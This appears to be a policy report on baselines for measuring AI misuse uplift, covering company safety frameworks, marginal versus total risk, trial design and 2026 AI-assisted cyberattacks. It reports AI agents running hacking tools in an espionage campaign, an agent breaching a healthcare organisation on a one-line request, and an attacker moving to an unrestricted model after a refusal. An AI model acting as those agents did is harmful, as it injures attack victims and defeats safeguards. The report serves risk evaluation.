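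| Company and threshold | Words that fix the comparison | Attacker assumed | Tools or experts named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological and chemical threats | "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools in general |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Not specified | Neither |
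| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | None; the model can "significantly help" | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Neither |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | Work that would "otherwise" require a leading specialist, given "the best AI models as of 2023" | A well-resourced team | Experts |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | "relative to a baseline without generative AI" | People or groups with low to medium resources | Neither |
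| Google, cyberattacks | The same | Not specified | Neither |
| Meta, weapons | "the level of uplift a model provides" | States and others, with high or low skill | Expert scores, where available, in its test reports |

OpenAI's phrase "unlimited access" rules out a weak baseline, such as someone with only an hour and a slow connection. But it is unclear whether "tools" includes a tutor or a paid consultant. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave examples, rating a model as low-risk if it was about as useful as textbooks and search engines.

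OpenAI also tracks a type of harm only if it is "net new", meaning that the same type of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI. A harm that experts could already cause can therefore count as new if AI lets beginners cause it, or lets experts cause it far more cheaply. This matters for harms such as phishing, where AI's main advantage over a skilled writer was speed.

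Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the only one in the table that compares AI with a human expert. A model meets it if the model could replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists for a team with, for example, millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 to better match the danger the company had in mind. The baseline is strong because such a team can already do a great deal without AI, but it is hard to test because no trial could recruit enough of these specialists for a comparison group.

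Anthropic doesn't specify a baseline in its threshold for known weapons, but it used the internet as the baseline in its planning trials.

According to Williams and colleagues, Meta's 2025 framework put a model at the critical level only if an attack would not happen without "this particular model". If two companies each had a model that could enable the same attack, neither model would have met this test, because the attacker could use the other one. Meta has since dropped the test and now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack, so both could qualify. But the framework's introduction, which defines the thresholds by uplift, doesn't state what the uplift is relative to.

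None of the thresholds in the table names a conventional security tool such as a password cracker or a fuzzer. OpenAI's cyber threshold covers, among other things, a model that automates both finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities. Fuzzers already automate part of the search, so an evaluator needs to know what they find before crediting the rest to AI. Williams and colleagues show that Amazon's February 2025 framework named a more specific baseline, "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Microsoft's framework from the same month also included AI models that anyone could download in its baseline.

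The industry's shared wording is no more precise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) concerns models that significantly help non-experts create biological threats "as compared to other baseline resources". Those resources could include a search engine, a practical course or an earlier chatbot. The Forum recommends using its threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or more safeguards. A vague baseline does less harm for that purpose.

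### The EU Code and the NIST guidance

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its descriptions of weapons and cyber risks refer to models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the harm they can do. These descriptions don't specify a year, a conventional tool or a skill level, so a company that signs the Code still has to choose its own baseline.

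Williams and colleagues note that the Code's commitment on securing models against theft appears to let companies take openly downloadable models into account. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model if a better one is free. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a company may also use competitors' models to justify weaker protection against misuse.

The US standards institute NIST has written voluntary guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In the second draft, from January 2025, NIST favours judging a model by its marginal risk and recommends that developers describe the attackers they have in mind, including their skills and resources. NIST therefore leaves both the attacker and the exact baseline to the developer, so two companies could follow the guidance and still get results that can't be compared.

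### Fixing the date

A fixed-date baseline consists of the tools available in a named past year, such as 2021 in OpenAI's framework. A moving baseline is updated to the tools available now, including AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a similar distinction and reports that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

A fixed-date baseline can include AI. OpenAI's baseline year is before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes GPT-4, which came out that March. The choice between these dates may matter little for planning a biological attack, since GPT-4 gave little help beyond internet access in OpenAI's trial. It probably matters more for writing software.

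Anthropic's phrase "2023 level online resources" is similarly ambiguous. ChatGPT was an online resource in 2023, so one evaluator could allow it while another banned it, and both could claim to have followed the wording. The footnote in Anthropic's 2026 policy avoids this problem by mentioning AI models explicitly.

Google excludes generative AI from the baseline but doesn't name a year, so its baseline could include conventional tools released last month. OpenAI's includes only tools from 2021. The difference matters in codebreaking, where Guess + Verify, the conventional attack that beat the neural network SALSA, had no efficient public program until recently. An evaluator using only 2021 software would have missed that program and made the AI look better.

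Biology has also changed for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Anthropic notes that made-to-order DNA has become cheaper and that laboratory supplies increasingly come in standard kits. If researchers compared a beginner using AI in 2026 with a beginner in 2021, they would partly be measuring these improvements. They can avoid this by giving both groups the same modern laboratory and restricting only the AI, but then the baseline is no longer strictly a 2021 baseline.

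As worded, Google's baseline would exclude PassGAN, a neural password guesser from 2017, because it is a generative AI system. OpenAI's baseline would probably include it, since it was available in 2021 and was not frontier AI.

### Comparing with models already released

OpenAI used a moving baseline before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. They then compared it with other downloadable models and with o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's services. The altered model did worse than o3 and, in biology, was at best slightly ahead of the other downloadable models. OpenAI cited these results in its decision to release gpt-oss.

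The comparison with other downloadable models shows what the release would add for an attacker who could already use them, but not whether those models were themselves dangerous. The comparison with o3 helps with this because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, which it defines relative to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI therefore had some evidence about the total danger as well as the increase.

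Several frameworks use different baselines at different stages. Google, for example, judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level by comparing it with a world without generative AI. When it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, it also considers other public models. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, its own release probably adds little risk.

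OpenAI likewise uses a 2021 baseline for its biological threshold, but it may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

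Anthropic made a larger change when it rewrote its framework in 2026. It had previously committed to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever competitors did, with an exception since 2024 for a competitor with weaker safeguards. It now argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development. Anthropic still promises to report the total risk remaining after its safeguards. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry's total risk is high, it must explain how it compares with competitors and what benefits it expects. If marginal risk is a major part of the justification, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report.

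A company can therefore find that its model is far more dangerous than the tools of 2021 and still release it with weaker safeguards than it had planned. Someone who reads only the threshold would miss this.

### The case for marginal risk

The best-known argument for judging models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add, comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Some people wanted to restrict models that anyone can download because the models could produce harmful information. Kapoor and colleagues argued that this isn't enough to justify a restriction. If the same information is easy to find with a search engine, restricting the model disadvantages its legitimate users and barely slows an attacker.

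Under their framework, analysts start with a specific threat and assess how large the risk already is and how well existing defences work. They then assess how much risk the model adds and how easily society could defend against it. When they applied the framework to earlier studies, they found that most had not shown how much risk open models added beyond existing technology. But they did find evidence of additional risk from fake sexual images of real people, so the framework doesn't always favour release.

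*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also prefers marginal risk for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, but recommends measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths. The paper warns that the baseline is often unclear, because it may or may not include current AI systems, and those may or may not include the company's own.

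Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Estimating the total risk of an AI-assisted pandemic requires predicting how many people will try to cause one and how many will succeed, and nobody has useful data on either. A trial can estimate how much a model changes one group's performance without those predictions.

### The boiling frog

The main objection to a moving baseline is that small increases can add up unnoticed, which is known as the "boiling frog" problem. In an invented example, attackers succeed 10 per cent of the time with tools from a fixed past year, and a company then releases three models.

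| Invented figures | Success rate | Gain over previous release | Ratio to previous release | Gain over fixed date | Ratio to fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of the fixed date | 10% | – | – | – | – |
| First model | 20% | +10 | 2.0 | +10 | 2.0 |
| Second model | 30% | +10 | 1.5 | +20 | 3.0 |
| Third model | 40% | +10 | 1.3 | +30 | 4.0 |

Suppose the company adds safeguards only when a model raises success by more than 15 points. No model exceeds this threshold when compared with the previous release (or, for the first model, the old tools), but the second model does when compared with the fixed-date baseline. Ratios against the moving baseline look even more reassuring, because they fall from 2.0 to 1.3 while attackers keep improving at the same pace.

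Each time, the company would be right that its new model added only 10 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk can rise undetected across the industry in this way. A company could reduce the problem by leaving its own earlier models out of the baseline. The company in the example would then be responsible for all 30 points, since it released all three models. But if three different companies had released them, each could still include the others' models in its baseline.

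When several models could each cause the same harm, responsibility can almost disappear. A comment in the discussion of the forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* gives invented figures for developers racing to build a superintelligent AI. The figures fit an 80 per cent chance that each developer succeeds and a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe if any of them does. With *n* developers, the total risk is then

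0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

One developer creates a risk of 72 per cent, two create 86.4 per cent and three create 89.3 per cent. With three developers, each can truthfully claim that stopping alone would reduce the risk by less than 3 points, even though the risk would fall by about 89 points if all three stopped. The same reasoning applies to misuse when an attacker needs only one of several capable models.

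A defender of marginal risk could reply that a company controls only its own release. If the 30 per cent model is already free to download, blocking the 40 per cent model prevents only the additional 10 percentage points. This is correct for a single decision, but the release also raises the baseline for the next one. A competitor may cite it when weakening its own safeguards, and the first company's calculation doesn't include that additional risk.

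Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies can reliably tell when a competitor's model makes their own safeguards pointless. A company would have to know how capable the other model is and how well its developer protects it, but developers keep some of this information secret. The company would also have to assume that attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The last assumption is especially doubtful because two models may have different strengths.

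Even a correct comparison lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. Biosecurity is a closer parallel to the companies' argument, since one more laboratory working with a virus that many already study may add little risk. But strict regulation of those laboratories limits how far the total risk can rise.

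### Which decisions suit each baseline

A fixed-date or AI-free baseline suits decisions about the total danger from AI. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines or network defences should plan for the full 30-point increase in the example, however many releases it took. A company can use the same baseline to decide when a type of misuse has become serious enough to need safeguards. The baseline is much less helpful for choosing between two new models, because once attackers using AI are far more capable than attackers were in 2021, nearly every new model will exceed the threshold.

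A moving baseline is better for deciding whether a particular release would make things worse. It should include the most helpful model the attacker could actually get, which may not be the company's previous model. For an ordinary criminal, the baseline should exclude models offered only to vetted customers and models with safeguards the criminal can't bypass.

Releasing a downloadable model calls for both comparisons, because the company can't take it back. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says comparing a new model with other available models can be valuable, but calls it a "slippery slope" to make a company's open releases depend on comparisons with its previous ones. In the example, a company could limit the gain to 15 points over the best downloadable model and 25 over the fixed-date baseline. The third model would meet the first limit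 but not the second.

A company needs the most evidence when it lowers existing safeguards because of a competitor. The moving baseline is relevant because the competitor's model may have made some protections useless. But if the company compares its model only with the competitor's, it can't tell whether both are too dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes fixed historical standards from marginal risk in release decisions. When a company reports both results, a large total risk is much harder to miss, even if the marginal increase is small.

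## Can a strong baseline understate the danger?

A strong baseline prevents evaluators from crediting AI with what a free program already does, but it can also lead them to underestimate the danger. If AI barely beats an excellent conventional alternative, they may conclude that AI adds little risk, even though most attackers could never have used that alternative, or couldn't have afforded to use it as often.

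### Attackers who can't run the best tools

Many conventional tools work well only for skilled users. The list of memory functions cut Codex's lead over CodeQL from 31 leaks to 17, but a beginner probably couldn't have written it. Publishing only the smaller lead would have understated a beginner's gain by almost half.

A strong baseline has to be realistic for the attacker and competently run. These requirements can conflict when the attacker is a beginner, who may be able to download a tool but not use it well. The sensible solution is to run the tool as well as that attacker would with whatever help they could realistically get.

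Cybercriminals can get considerable help without AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. It describes a service industry in which some groups specialise in breaking into systems, others rent out networks of hijacked computers, and most criminals rely on ready-made resources. Low-skill criminals found AI coding tools of little use compared with ready-made scripts, and the people who used AI for programming were mostly skilled already.

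A beginner's real alternative can therefore be much better than the beginner's own ability. If a study gives its control group only a search engine, it may credit AI with help that a real beginner could have bought or downloaded.

This reply has limits. Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026, before a reported rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn, and they didn't study governments or serious organised crime. Ready-made scripts also work mainly against common targets. The reply is even weaker in biology, where a would-be attacker can't download the finished product. But these limits are reasons to fit the baseline to each attacker rather than use a weak one for all of them.

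### The same success rate at a tenth of the cost

AI can also make attacks more common without making any single attempt more likely to succeed. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the speed and scale of attacks. They argue that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for the most demanding stages of an attack.

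In an invented example, an attacker has $100,000 to spend on one of two methods.

| Invented figures | Conventional method | AI method |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 5% | 5% |
| Cost per attempt | $1,000 | $100 |
| Attempts for $100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected successes | 5 | 50 |
| Cost per success | $20,000 | $2,000 |

A study that compared only success rates would find a difference of zero and a ratio of 1, and would report no uplift, even though the attacker can expect ten times as many successes for the same money.

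Lower costs can also make new targets profitable to attack, such as small organisations. If each success earns the attacker $10,000, an average attempt brings in $500. The conventional method then loses $500 per attempt, while the AI method makes a profit of $400.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they do as separate factors. In simplified form:

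Expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × damage per success

If AI multiplies the number of attempts by ten, expected harm also rises tenfold, even if the other two factors stay the same.

A case in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) shows how scale can make up for a low success rate. A French-speaking hacker, probably a novice-to-intermediate programmer, used AI to build an automated system to exploit a publicly known flaw. It scanned 9,180 machines and took data from 54 of them, a success rate of 0.6 per cent. The case doesn't show how much the AI added, because criminals were scanning the internet automatically long before chatbots. Measuring that would require knowing how long the same person would have taken to write or buy such a system without AI.

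A comparison with a strong baseline can still show a gain in scale when both methods get the same resources. If the evaluator in the invented example gives each method $100,000 and counts successes, the AI succeeds 50 times and the conventional method 5 times. The misleading result came from measuring success per attempt, not from the strength of the baseline. A weaker baseline would have made the AI look better, but only by showing a per-attempt advantage that doesn't exist.

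Counting the time an attack takes can also favour the conventional baseline, as it would in a comparison with neural password guessers that produce guesses far more slowly than conventional programs.

Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation. Evaluators would compare how long AI, people and non-AI tools take on each difficult stage. They would also record how often the AI succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets.

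Making one stage of an attack cheaper may barely reduce the total cost. If planning accounts for 10 per cent of a project's cost, making it ten times cheaper saves only 9 per cent. Cybercriminals also have to manage customers and turn what they steal into money, and Hughes and colleagues describe this dull work as a key barrier to growth. They found that AI had been most disruptive in logistics and automation, including running fake accounts and writing messages for frauds. A test of hacking skill would not measure most of these uses.

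### Agents that run conventional tools

Comparing AI against tools makes sense for a password guesser like PassGAN, which replaces another program, but less sense for an agent that can run the other program itself. In a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attacker connected open-source penetration-testing tools to the coding agent Claude Code, which then ran them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gave this attacker the maximum risk score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk attackers used a comparable number of techniques, but this one stood out for how much of the operation the agent ran without human help.

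A useful study of an agent like this measures how much more the tools achieve when the agent runs them than when a person or a simple script does. *Beyond Automation* used a suitable design, because both groups of testers had the same toolkit and only one had an AI agent to help use it. *FuzzingBrain-Bench* may understate what an attacker's agent could do, because it barred its models from fuzzing.

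Researchers still need to measure what the tools can do without AI. In an invented example, a standard script breaks into 20 of 100 test networks, a beginner running the same tools by hand breaks into 25, an AI agent breaks into 45, and an expert working alone breaks into 50. The agent gives the beginner only 20 more break-ins and does worse than the expert. If only the agent's result were reported, a headline might credit AI with all 45 break-ins, and readers couldn't tell how much of the agent's success came from the free tools it was running.

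### Beginners and experts

A trial that finds no benefit for beginners is weak evidence about experts. In Active Site's laboratory trial, AI gave beginners no clear advantage. A trained biologist would know better what to ask, be more likely to notice a wrong answer, and already have the manual skills the beginners lacked. A model might therefore become dangerous in the hands of experts well before a trial with beginners could detect the danger.

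Some past attackers had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with advanced degrees, and the FBI concluded that a US biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

On the other hand, experts can already do more without AI, so they may have less to gain. There are also far more beginners. The total harm depends on how many people in each group would attempt an attack and how much AI raises their chance of success.

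| Invented figures | Beginners | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People who would try | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.3% | 50% |
| Ratio | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Additional successes | 2 | 3 |

Here the ratio is higher for beginners, but experts account for more of the additional attacks. If there were twice as many beginners, they would account for more, and no trial can measure how many people would attempt an attack.

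The evidence on whether experts or novices gain more from AI is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 biology trial, experts gained more than students, but the experts also had a less restricted model. In the cybersecurity trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices seemed to gain more than people with technical training, though the estimates were very uncertain.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines estimates by human experts and by language models simulating experts. It reports no clear relationship between attackers' skill and how much AI increases the risk they pose. The largest estimated increase was for phishing by the least capable attackers, and the estimated risk fell in two scenarios with more capable attackers. Since attackers can choose not to use AI, these falls may be noise, or the estimators may have expected some attackers to rely on AI when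 they shouldn't. The estimates are judgements about hypothetical attacks, and the models involved are now about a year out of date.

Trials with experts are also harder to run, because experts are scarce and two small groups may differ a lot in skill before anyone uses AI. Researchers can instead have each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, with half using AI first. This compares each expert's performance with and without AI, although what they learn on the first task may help them with the second.

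### Attacks reported in 2026

Reports of real attacks support the argument about cost and speed more clearly than they support the other arguments. On 24 November 2026, staff of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers were using AI agents built for authorised security testing, which ran tools that a typical attacker could already get.

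The NCSC staff still called the result "an uplift in capability". Compared with human attackers who didn't use them, the agents worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned instantly from failures and cost little to run. They were easy to detect, but the NCSC staff warned that later versions might be stealthier. An evaluator who looked only for new kinds of attack would have found no uplift.

The finding also shows why the conventional comparison still matters. Since the weaknesses were already known, an ordinary vulnerability scanner might have found many of them. If it would have found 90 per cent, most of the benefit came from automation that attackers already had, but the AI agents made a much larger difference if it would have found only 10 per cent.

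In one case, the attacker seems to have needed little skill. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, based on an account by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one, and the agent broke in within 90 minutes. Expert tools seem like the wrong baseline for this person, but a skilled attacker in a hurry might have typed the same short request.

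The lack of novelty may not last. The autumn attacks relied heavily on cheap open models, and a week later the NCSC published a more serious warning about the best models, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaws.

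Two studies of attackers' own AI use disagree about who benefits. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) examined records of the instructions that attackers gave to AI tools. Biasini and colleagues at the security research group Cisco Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Beginners built malicious software that technically worked but did little, and they struggled to improve it, while skilled attackers built sophisticated programs.

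Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. When they removed technical skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest. They concluded that the attackers who gained the most from AI were not necessarily the most skilled.

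Neither study measures uplift, because neither shows what the attackers could have done without AI. Suppose a skilled attacker scores 90 with AI and 70 without it, while a beginner scores 40 with AI and 5 without it. The skilled attacker's work is far more impressive, as Biasini and colleagues found, but AI adds 35 points to the beginner's score and only 20 to the skilled attacker's. A separate problem is that Guru and colleagues designed their score to show which cases deserve attention, not to predict whether an attack will succeed.

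Selena Larson of the security company Proofpoint is more sceptical. In *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026), she accepts that AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks but says it has often lowered their quality. Proofpoint frequently finds malicious software that doesn't work. One phishing group used to send convincing messages, but since it adopted AI, its emails have often failed to match their subject lines, and some have been blank.

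This evidence is valuable because it compares the same group before and after it adopted AI. But worse messages can still produce more victims. If the group's success rate per message fell by half but it sent five times as many messages, it would fool 2.5 times as many people. Larson's examples are compatible with the NCSC's finding, since attacks can become sloppier, cheaper and more numerous at the same time.

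### Why incident reports have no control group

After an AI-assisted attack, investigators can't observe how the same attacker would have done against the same target without AI. Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't isn't a reliable substitute, because attackers choose whether to use it. If skilled attackers adopt AI first, AI-assisted attacks will look more sophisticated even if AI contributed nothing.

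Cisco Talos' *Spy vs spy* warns that most of the benefits of generative AI can't be determined from finished malware. A working program looks much the same whether its author spent an hour on it with AI or a month without AI, but the time saved may be AI's whole uplift.

Investigators also see an unrepresentative sample. The Talos records came from attackers who had accidentally exposed them online, so careful attackers are probably under-represented. Proofpoint may see more of the clumsy attacks because they are easier to catch. Anthropic's sample contains only Claude users whom the company caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. The share of those accounts that Anthropic rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

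A rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't prove that attacks overall have increased. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still had not seen one on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks dating back to September. New attacks may have taken time to come to light, or existing attackers may have switched to AI. In the second case, the number of attacks using AI could rise from 100 to 400 a month while the total stayed at 1,000.

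The nearest thing to a control group might be attackers who lose access to AI, for example because a company bans their accounts. Researchers could compare what they achieved before and after. But Biasini and colleagues watched one attacker abandon a restricted model for an unrestricted version, which completed the task. If banned attackers did the same, the comparison would measure the difference between two AI models rather than between having AI and having none.

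## What should a baseline standard require?

Reports of real attacks have no control group, so evidence about what AI adds has to come from studies where researchers choose the comparison. Several groups have proposed rules that cover part of this choice, but none of these groups set out to compare AI with attackers' conventional tools.

### What existing proposals ask for

STREAM, a 2025 standard for published reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, has the most detailed reporting rules. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society for the standard, which has 28 criteria. Under STREAM, a company that compares its model with people should say how many took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them and how they scored. It should also say how much time they had, which tools they could use and what incentive they had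 to try hard. People who are rushed or bored set an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

A company with no human baseline should explain why and give readers another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues accept that testing people is sometimes illegal, dangerous or too expensive, and that readers learn little from it once earlier models have far outscored experts. The usual replacement is an earlier model, but they warn that a series of small increases between models can then hide a large overall increase (the "boiling frog" problem). As an alternative, they describe having a panel of experts agree on which scores would worry them.

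In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three company reports published before the standard existed. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models and showed that it did somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, which made the same results look much more serious, because Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three.

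STREAM grades only how well a company describes its tests. A company could get full marks for carefully describing a weak baseline, such as five students with an hour each. The first version also excludes uplift trials and gives only preliminary advice on them.

One of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is that researchers should specify and justify the control condition. The control might be no tool, an alternative tool, standard practice, or a placebo interface that looks the same but has its AI features switched off. The control and treatment conditions should be identical except for the AI. Following the guidelines takes a lot of work, and nobody has yet tested whether doing so improves studies.

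The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted each study to name the technology or way of working that AI displaces, and wanted studies in the same setting to use a standard set of control conditions where possible. This would make results easier to compare, but a weakness in the standard set would affect every study that used it. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, so their proposals may not reflect what companies would accept.

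For human baselines, McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to a 2025 checklist by Wei and colleagues. In McCaslin and colleagues' summary, researchers should calculate how many participants they need, avoid recruiting from a narrow group, allow enough time and suitable tools, reward good performance, and report human and AI scores with the same statistics.

Computer security has had similar advice for longer. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers from leading conferences and found at least three of ten common errors in every one. One of the ten is an inappropriate baseline, which means comparing a new system with too few alternatives, or only with similar systems. They recommend including simple models in the comparison and checking whether a method without machine learning would also work.

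Several of the same researchers later compiled a list of nine errors for language models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) found at least one of them in each of 72 security papers, but the list doesn't cover the choice of baseline. The researchers meant it to complement the older list, so they weren't suggesting that the problem had gone away, but a reviewer who uses only the newer list won't be prompted to look for a missing conventional tool.

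These proposals all call for researchers to describe the comparison fully, and most call for both sides to work under similar conditions. They give little guidance on who should set up a conventional tool or how much computing time it should get. The cases in earlier sections suggest seven requirements, some of which go beyond the proposals.

| Requirement | Error it prevents | Closest existing rule |
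|---|---|---|
| Name the attacker and the tool AI would replace | Applying a correct result to the wrong attacker | McCaslin and colleagues for the attacker, Paskov and colleagues for the tool |
| Match budgets and information | Crediting AI with extra time, money or hints | The trial guidelines |
| Tune both sides equally | Crediting AI with the researchers' own effort | The guidelines for neural fuzzers |
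| Let tool experts run the tools | Making a good tool look weak | None of these |
| Include more than one baseline | Crediting AI with a benefit that any extra help would bring | Arp and colleagues |
| Fix the choice in advance | Picking the comparison that gives the preferred answer | STREAM and the trial guidelines |
| Publish enough to check it | Leaving mistakes where nobody can find them | All of them, in part |

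### The attacker and the tool AI would replace

Uplift is easier to define once researchers have described the attacker, as Romero-Severson and colleagues argue from their trial at Los Alamos. For a lone beginner with poor equipment, success might mean finishing a procedure. For an attacker who needs a certain quantity of a product, researchers would have to measure how much of a harmless substitute each participant made. The type of attacker also determines which tools participants should get, since a study of a lone beginner shouldn't provide expensive software.

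The trial guidelines include a template for stating a result, with blanks for the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the alternative and the period. The computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues fits the template well. It found that among beginners answering biology questions, access to mid-2025 models raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points compared with internet search alone. The 2023 headlines about PassGAN don't fit because they don't name an alternative.

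### Equal budgets, information and effort

Comparing AI with a baseline at equal hours can produce a different result from comparing them at equal cost, as the comparisons of AI agents with professional hackers showed. Researchers can report both, so a standard doesn't need to be limited to one. They should also report results at several budgets, because one password-guessing tool can be ahead after a million guesses and another after a billion.

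Information is harder to match. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that even their improved comparison for Gemini has this problem on one test, where the experts had to identify every correct answer to a virology question while Gemini only had to choose one option. The easier format can also hide progress between models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59 per cent on it, but on the harder one o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44.

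An AI system may also have seen the answers during training. In an experiment by Evertz and colleagues, adding a fifth of the test data to a model's training data raised its score by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A conventional tool can't gain this way unless somebody tunes it on the same test. Researchers can reduce the problem by using targets that became public only after the model's training ended.

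In a trial with people, even instructions can give one group an advantage. Some researchers teach the AI group how to use a chatbot, and that training may include useful biology. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving both groups the same training.

The placebo interface is less suitable for misuse studies. Giving both groups matching interfaces isolates what the model adds, so researchers don't credit the AI with the benefits of a better-designed interface. But an attacker who uses a commercial chatbot gets its convenient interface as well as the model. A study of the attacker's total gain should therefore let each group use the products as they are sold.

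Effort is the easiest of the three to record, but researchers report it least. A paper could state how many hours its researchers spent tuning each side and how many configurations they tried. Readers would then know to distrust a narrow win by the side that got far more effort.

A baseline would be stronger if a specialist set up the conventional tool. This could be one of the tool's developers or a professional who uses it every day, and they would need the same sample data and deadline as the AI team. For some comparisons, Arp and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: software that automatically selects and tunes simple machine-learning models. They say it can't replace an experienced analyst, but it sets a minimum that a more complex system should beat. Such software wouldn't configure a password cracker or a fuzzer.

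A specialist's configuration may be too strong a baseline for beginners, so researchers can run the tool with both its default settings and the specialist's, much as Li and colleagues did with CodeQL.

### The cost of another comparison group

Adding another baseline to a comparison between programs takes some computing time and a few days of one person's work, so researchers have little excuse for leaving one out. In a trial with people, adding one can cost more than the rest of the study.

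Researchers can estimate the number of people they need in each group, *n*, from the success rate they expect with AI (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀):

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (its power). Telling a 5 per cent success rate from 10 per cent requires 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

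The trial guidelines recommend a stricter limit of 0.5 per cent on false alarms, because early studies in a new field set precedents. This raises the requirement by about 70 per cent.

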